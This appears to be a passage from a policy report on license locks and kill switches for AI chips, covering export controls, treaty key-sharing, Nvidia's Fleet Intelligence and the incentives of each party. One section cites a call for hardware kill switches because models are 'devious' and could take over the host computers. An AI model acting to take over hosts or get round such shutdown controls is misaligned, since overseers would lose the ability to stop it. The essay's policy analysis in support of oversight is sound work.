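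The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

A license lock would have given users some time before a similar order took effect. Suppose chips have 18-day licenses and a one-week reserve, with renewals spread evenly over time. After a refusal, the first chips would stop on day 7 and the last on day 25. By day 18, when the government changed its mind, about 61 percent would have stopped. With a reserve of 18 days or more, none would have stopped by then. Such a reserve leaves time to appeal a bad decision but slows enforcement.

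### Why a foreign buyer might accept the lock

Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reports that the June order left American allies unsettled when they arrived at a summit the following week, and that the cutoff strengthened Europe's campaign for technological independence.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the fears overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a suspected security problem, and thinks a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to itself than by shutting off its most profitable companies. His reading of the motive is fair, but it offers buyers limited reassurance because a hasty order also stops the service.

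In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. According to Reiners, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the declaration and made guaranteed access to advanced chips and models his main request, but returned without even an informal promise.

A chip lock would make Europe's dependence on American chips more immediate. If Washington stopped selling chips to Europe today, existing data centers would keep running and slowly fall behind, but with a lock they could stop within weeks. A buyer would need something substantial in return for accepting that risk.

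The simplest reason for a buyer to accept a kill switch is that they might not get chips without one. Petrie suggests that vendors could sell locked chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. The offer could persuade a buyer in a country with tight restrictions, but a European company that can already buy unlocked chips would gain nothing from it.

Buyers could also ask for a share of the key. Foster argues that the rest of the free world won't accept a US president deciding alone who may run GPUs, and says that scientists he knows in Europe and Asia deeply distrust the American government. Under his four-of-six rule, France, Germany and the Netherlands could together block licenses for American chips, if the rule covered those chips. If Washington objected to licensing the three countries' own chips, they would still need a fourth country's approval.

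Or buyers could demand guaranteed access that no government can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues describe how a leading country's AI model could run on secure chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately, and its access couldn't be revoked, but it couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would give Europe the lasting access that Viola failed to obtain, at least for models already on the chips. The supplier would also give up its power to shut that use down.

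Without some concession of this kind, buyers have reason to look for other suppliers. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded up to €180 million in cloud contracts to four European providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europe Doesn't Need to Decouple From US Tech*. The article argues that Europe mainly needs to know that it could stop using American technology if it had to. A buyer with a credible second supplier could accept a locked chip with less worry, but a threat to let its licenses lapse would also put less pressure on it.

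### Licensing under a treaty

A treaty could replace one supplier's discretion with rules that apply to everyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" under which a national regulator or treaty body would set computing quotas and issue the licenses. Licenses could renew automatically in normal times. An expert panel would regularly revise the limit on training, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

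Buyers would then know in advance why they might lose a license. But one ground that Al Ramiah and colleagues list is that a chip "falls under new export control regimes". Unless the treaty specified whose export controls counted, a supplier could change its own rules and cut off a buyer much as before.

Petrie and colleagues suggest an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to track chip production. A licensing body would need more power than the IAEA, whose inspectors can report a violation but can't switch off a reactor. With the license key, it could stop a member's data centers. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an institution that all the major powers trusted with that authority, and they would let a group of states set the rules jointly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also cites multi-party approval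 as a safeguard against misuse, but warns that chips with built-in enforcement still have severe, unsolved security problems.

Who belongs to the group matters as much as how it votes. The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* begins with an agreement among the allied states that produce advanced chips. These states could require that chips slow down or stop without continuing approval, and that several parties sign before a frontier training run begins. These rules would restrain each producer, but a country that only buys chips would have no say unless the producers gave it a key.

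Rival powers would need a different arrangement. Suppose the United States and two allies hold three keys, and China and two partners hold the other three. If a license needs three signatures, each side can license its own chips indefinitely, so the treaty restrains neither. If it needs four, neither side can run its chips without at least one signature from the other. Each could then shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign, and the main protection against abuse would be the threat of retaliation.

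*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions a more direct version, in which each party to a treaty signs the licenses for the other's chips. China would sign for American chips and the United States for Chinese ones. But a state could very likely break such a lock on current chips.

A treaty would have to cover the keys that sign firmware as well as the license key. Otherwise, even if the treaty divided the license key carefully, either government could respond to a refused license by having Nvidia or Huawei sign firmware without the lock.

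## What vendors, operators, developers and governments want

Whether a vendor would sign firmware without the lock depends on what it would gain or lose. The other parties also control steps the lock depends on, and most of them would lose money if a chip stopped.

| Party | What it gains from a lock | What it loses | The step it controls | How it could weaken the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Perhaps new markets, and less blame for smuggling | Buyers who distrust the lock | Writes and signs the firmware | Sign a version without the check |
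| Operator | Protection against theft | Uptime, resale value, some secrecy | Installs updates and relays licenses | Refuse updates, save up licenses, hide who rents the chips |
| Developer | Assurance that rivals must stop too | Control over its own training runs | Chooses what the chips compute | Misdescribe a run, or move it to unlocked chips |
| Government | Power over chips after their sale | Export revenue and buyers' trust | Decides who gets a license | License favored companies, or press the vendor for unlocked firmware |

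### Nvidia's position since 2025

In spring 2025, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The company now requires some customers to show where their chips are, but it has announced nothing that would stop a chip from running.

3DTested reports that Nvidia published its August 2025 statement against kill switches in both English and Chinese. A week earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip that the U.S. government had recently cleared for sale to China. Nvidia therefore had to reassure Chinese buyers as well as persuade Congress. Its sales in China were $17 billion, or 13 percent of its total sales, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

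The engineering would have cost very little, at least for tracking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The checks would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia's total sales that fiscal year were about $131 billion ($17 billion ÷ 0.13), so the expense can't explain its resistance. Transformer attributes the resistance to fear of losing foreign customers' trust, which is more plausible.

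In the August statement, Nvidia endorsed monitoring software that customers knowingly use. In December 2025 it announced such a product, Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an optional service that customers install themselves. Wccftech quotes the company's assurance that no feature lets Nvidia or "a remote actor" disable a GPU. That assurance describes the chips as they are now, but Nvidia writes their firmware and could add such a feature.

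The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has told Congress that tracking might not work. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips.

Congressman Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. He said that when he discussed the bill's technical side with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. The only source for the account is Foster, who cosponsored the bill. His account also concerns tracking and not a lock, and Reuters described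 a lock in 2025 as more complex to build.

Nvidia's public statements are better evidence than Foster's memory of the conversation. The company confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia as calling location checks by software "technically feasible to develop". On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying the tool lets them "verify the identity and location of their products" for Commerce Department audits.

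Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* calls the new requirement a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light export controls. Huang had resigned earlier in November over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under US investigation for possible smuggling, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Nvidia announced the requirement a day before House committees questioned him.

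Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told senators that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him as saying that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

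The timing suggests that pressure from Congress led Nvidia to act. By then, Nvidia also had fewer sales to lose by offending Chinese buyers. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. But it still has other foreign customers who might object to a kill switch.

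### What Fleet Intelligence can and can't do

To use Fleet Intelligence, an operator installs a small program on each server. Nvidia says the program reads data such as temperature, power use and errors and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The program is open source, so operators can see what it collects, and it can't change the server's settings. It also requests attestation reports from the GPUs once a day or on demand. Another Nvidia service compares the GPUs' firmware with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

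Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The tool can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but it can't cryptographically confirm their identity or firmware. The tool now covers 100,000 GPUs, about enough for one leading training cluster.

Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the tool would establish a chip's location. The dashboard displays servers by site, but operators can set those groupings themselves. If the location came only from the operator's entries or from an internet address, a dishonest operator could fake it. Attestation would prove that a genuine chip had answered, but not where it was. A timed reply, as described earlier, would give better evidence of location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has announced neither the method nor a start date.

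An operator could also shut the program down, because it runs on the host. Nvidia would notice that the program had stopped reporting but wouldn't know why. Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia's main sanction against a customer is to stop selling to it. Huang testified that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Chips already delivered keep running after a customer is cut off.

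The tool has no lock, but a licensing authority could still use its daily reports to confirm that newer chips were running locked firmware. Operators could send license requests over the same connection.

### Operators

Cloud companies already accept a good deal of monitoring when it helps them run their machines. Lambda, an American neocloud, tested Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, before its release, and Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised it for catching "both active failures and early warning signs". IREN, another operator, gave Nvidia feedback on early versions. But Li was praising the tool for helping to keep GPUs healthy, and operators may well object to a kill switch because it can cause downtime.

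A license lock could intrude less on customers' secrets than this monitoring does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. A basic operating license needs only a chip's identity and a number. If the authority also asked what each customer was computing, that would conflict with the confidentiality operators promise to the developers who rent their chips.

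Trade associations have objected that many data centers have no internet connection and so couldn't comply with a tracking law. This is a fair criticism of location checks that run over a network, but not of offline licensing, because a technician can carry the licenses into the data center.

Lower resale prices could cost operators more than an occasional outage. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion, and its owner expects to sell the chips after four years for a fifth of that, or $800 million. If used chips sold for a quarter less because buyers weren't sure of getting licenses, the owner would lose $200 million. By the earlier estimate, a wrongful one-week shutdown would waste about $15 million of chip time. An authority could limit the resale loss by promising to license any lawful buyer within a few days.

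If buyers pay more for chips without the locked firmware, owners of unlocked chips also have a reason to refuse the update, because installing it would lower the resale price.

In return for accepting kill switches, operators would get chips that are useless to thieves. A server with eight accelerators holds about $320,000 worth of chips at $40,000 each, and a thief could not get new licenses for them once the owner had reported the theft. But a company that already has guards and cameras may not value this protection much.

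Licensing paperwork would cost large operators less per chip. If it required staff costing $2 million a year, it would add $20 per chip a year at a company with 100,000 chips and $2,000 at one with 1,000. The largest cloud companies might therefore tolerate a licensing system that drove small competitors out of business. Neoclouds that earn their money from restricted customers would have the most reason to resist, and they are also the ones who know who is renting the chips.

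### A developer's own switch

In a 2025 speech at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, Richard Ho, then head of hardware at OpenAI, called for kill switches in the hardware of AI clusters. He said that safety work in software assumes people can always pull the plug, and he wanted to make sure they can because "the models are really devious". TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that OpenAI's proposed measures also included monitoring for abnormal behavior and secure ways of running programs on the chips.

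A switch that the developer controls is much easier to build than one that a government could use against the developer. A developer such as OpenAI would want the switch to work, and its technicians could run a separate cable to it, guard it and test it every week, so an ordinary "off" command would be enough. The switch would have to act within seconds and resist a model that had taken over the host computers. It wouldn't have to survive a laboratory attack by the chips' owner, because the owner would be using it.

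A government's kill switch has to work even if everyone at the data center wants the chips to keep running, which makes it harder to build and slower to act than one that can rely on their cooperation.

A kill switch controlled by the developer and one controlled by an outsider could share some parts, especially firmware that the host can't alter. But the developer's switch gives outsiders no assurance, because if OpenAI held the only key, it could keep licensing its own chips when a regulator or a competitor thought it should stop. Ho's proposal is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a switch controlled by someone else. TechRadar's account of the speech mentions no law or regulator.

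A chip could require two licenses, one from the developer and one from the authority. Either party could then stop the chip by withholding its license, but accidental stops would also be more likely. If each license had a 0.1 percent chance of arriving late at a given renewal, the chance that at least one was late would be about 0.2 percent.

American developers have reason to favor a lock on exported chips, because it would weaken Chinese competitors without interrupting their own training runs. A lock on domestic chips would put those runs at risk. Developers might still accept one if every serious rival had the same lock, since a company that wants to slow down may fear being the only one to do so.

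American developers' interests also differ from Nvidia's because they can buy the chips Nvidia doesn't export, while Nvidia does better when more customers compete for its chips. In 2025 Nvidia led successful lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over China in buying AI chips. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang testified that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill, according to The Business Times.

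### Companies that hold every role

Google is the vendor, operator and developer for its TPUs. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes. Google didn't respond to questions about this. If the report is right, Google could probably meet a tracking requirement with little trouble, but a lock that worked against Google itself would be harder to achieve.

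Suppose the authority refuses to renew licenses in the last week of an important training run. A developer using Nvidia's chips would have to persuade Nvidia to risk prosecution by signing unlocked firmware for a customer. At Google, the executives who wanted to finish the run would also employ the engineers who sign the firmware. Google would face the same legal risk as Nvidia but benefit much more, and fewer outsiders would need to know.

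Outsiders also have less chance to examine such chips. Gu and colleagues could investigate Nvidia's firmware because they had an H100 server, but independent researchers can't do the same with a TPU that never leaves Google's buildings.

An outside auditor would therefore have to check the firmware. After auditing a release, the auditor could give the authority the expected hash, and the chips' attestation reports would have to match that hash rather than one Google supplied. The auditor would also need to visit the data center and choose chips at random, since Google could otherwise send reports only from the machines it wanted to show.

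Joint signing of firmware or a wired-in license key would be stronger. The chip's manufacturer, TSMC or one of its few competitors, could help verify the wiring because it is separate from Google and has the final design, but it couldn't verify firmware that Google installed later. Alternatively, the separately made network card that Petrie and Aarne suggested for flexHEG would put the lock in a part that Google hadn't designed, although Google's technicians would still have physical access to it.

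### Washington and Beijing

The US government wants to keep advanced chips from China's military and AI companies, but it also wants the world to buy American chips. At times it has taken a share of the revenue. In August 2025, President Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

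A licensing authority inside a government that takes a share of chip export sales would have a conflict of interest. A 15 percent share of a $40,000 chip is $6,000, so refusing an export license for 10,000 chips would cost the Treasury $60 million. The conflict is weaker for an operating license, which comes up for renewal after the government has collected its share. It doesn't disappear, because a country whose data centers had just been shut down would probably buy fewer American chips the next year.

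The White House and Congress also want different things. Trump has backed Huang's argument that export curbs hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Hindustan Times reports. But his administration has shown interest in tracking chips, and Taipei Times (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on possible "software or physical changes" to locate them better. Congress has pushed for stricter limits, and the AI Overwatch Act would give it a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to The Standard. A chip may run for five years or more, so its owner could face a very different licensing policy from the one in force when they bought it.

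China would gain nothing from a lock that Washington controlled. Fortune (2025) reported that when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025, they cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology to track, locate and remotely disable chips was mature. The regulators also pointed to the tracking bill in Congress. Nvidia denied the claim, and no public evidence shows that its H20 chip had such a feature. But a mandatory American lock would justify that suspicion about every later chip.

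The suspicion also suits China's effort to replace foreign chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the GPU designer Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) when it went public in December 2025, and that its shares rose 500 percent. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had risen 144 percent over the previous year. Beijing's approval matters to American vendors too, since Nvidia and AMD have sought import licenses there as well as export licenses in Washington.

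Chinese developers may be more willing than their government to accept chips with a kill switch. Transformer quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, as saying that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. A Chinese laboratory short of computing power might accept a locked Blackwell rather than go without, but Beijing could forbid the purchase. It could also order operators to reject firmware updates from abroad, which would keep a lock off the chips they already have.

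### Paying for cooperation with market access

The usual proposal is to let vendors sell more chips if the chips have security features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without tracking, the United States must either restrict exports to whole regions or accept smuggling, and that tracking would let it sell freely to trusted partners.

Six shipment-tracking companies made a similar case to Congress in June 2026. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). Neither these companies nor the Semiconductor Industry Association is a disinterested forecaster of what foreign buyers would do, because the companies could expect business from the law and the association's members could expect costs.

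Suppose a vendor sells $50 billion of unlocked chips abroad each year, and adding a lock would let it sell another $5 billion in restricted markets. If every exported chip had to have the lock, the vendor's total sales would rise only if it lost less than 10 percent of its existing foreign sales. Tracking might easily keep losses below that level. A kill switch is riskier because it gives buyers a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere.

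The vendor could avoid most of that loss by putting locks only in chips for the restricted markets. Smugglers would then buy unlocked chips in other countries, as they do now. Locking only some chips is therefore more useful for expanding sales than for stopping diversion.

Market access also works as a reward only while the government would otherwise block the exports. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point about tracking in Transformer's article, warning that Washington might soon lose interest in restricting China's access to chips. If it allowed unlocked exports, vendors would have no reason to build the lock. The events of November 2026 suggest that the threat of tougher laws can get Nvidia to act faster than the promise of new markets.

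### Liability

Vendors may earn money from chips that end up with smugglers. CNAS estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund values them at $5 billion to $7 billion, about 4 to 5 percent of Nvidia's sales in nearly the same period. Some of that value may be the smugglers' markup. When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by turning away a suspicious buyer, because another customer will buy the chips.

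US export law gives vendors a reason not to track their chips. Several export requirements depend on what a company knows about the final user, according to a June 2026 letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website. A vendor that tracks its chips will learn things that could make its next sale illegal. US rules also treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors may find such avoidance hard to prove when the chips have passed through several resellers.

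Congress could instead fine vendors for diverted chips whether or not they knew about the diversion. Suppose a vendor earns $20,000 on each chip and the authorities trace one diverted chip in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200,000 per traced chip ($20,000 ÷ 0.1) to make careless sales unprofitable. If location checks let the authorities trace eight in ten, a fine just over $25,000 would be enough. Under such a rule, vendors would want tracking, provided it also reduced the number of chips diverted. They could reasonably ask for a lower fine when a chip had a working lock, since a smuggled chip that stops working after a few weeks does much less harm.

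If a vendor had to compensate operators for wrongful shutdowns but paid nothing when a violator kept running, its engineers would write firmware that accepted doubtful licenses. The vendor should therefore be liable both when a firmware fault locks a compliant operator's chips and when one leaves a violator's chips running. The authority, which decides whom to refuse, should pay for its own mistakes, perhaps from a fund supported by license fees.

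### Independent testing

In July 2025, industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of tracking technology before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a delaying tactic. It says that prototypes already run on H100s, and that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

The advocates have the stronger argument on tracking, particularly now that Nvidia requires it of some customers. But the industry's caution about a kill switch is justified, because no working prototype is public and a fault could stop a customer's work. A trial on a few thousand chips whose owners volunteered would measure how often the lock failed, and a legal deadline would keep it from dragging on.

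A January 2026 US rule made independent testing in the United States a condition of some chip sales to China, to verify the chips' performance and security, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States first. Testing a lock before shipment would not be enough, because the vendor can change the firmware afterwards. The tester should not depend on the vendor for future contracts, so the authority could choose the laboratory and bill the vendor.

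### Keeping licensing out of the vendor's hands

Nvidia already judges whether the firmware on its own chips is genuine. If it also issued operating licenses, it could be lenient with its best customers, delay licenses for a company that had started buying from AMD, or refuse to license used chips so that it could sell new ones. Operators and rival vendors would have reason to prefer that an outside authority issue the licenses.

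Moving the decision to the Commerce Department would solve the problem of competition but leave the vendor with considerable influence. Infobae, citing The New York Times, reports that a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The account doesn't establish that the contact caused the transfer. Huang also told senators that he had donated $25 million toward the White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times.

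A separate licensing office, with no role in promoting exports and no share of the revenue, would be harder to sway. It could publish each refusal and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help smugglers, and let operators appeal before their reserve licenses ran out. If it also published approvals, competitors and Congress could see whether a large customer had received a license that a smaller one could not get.
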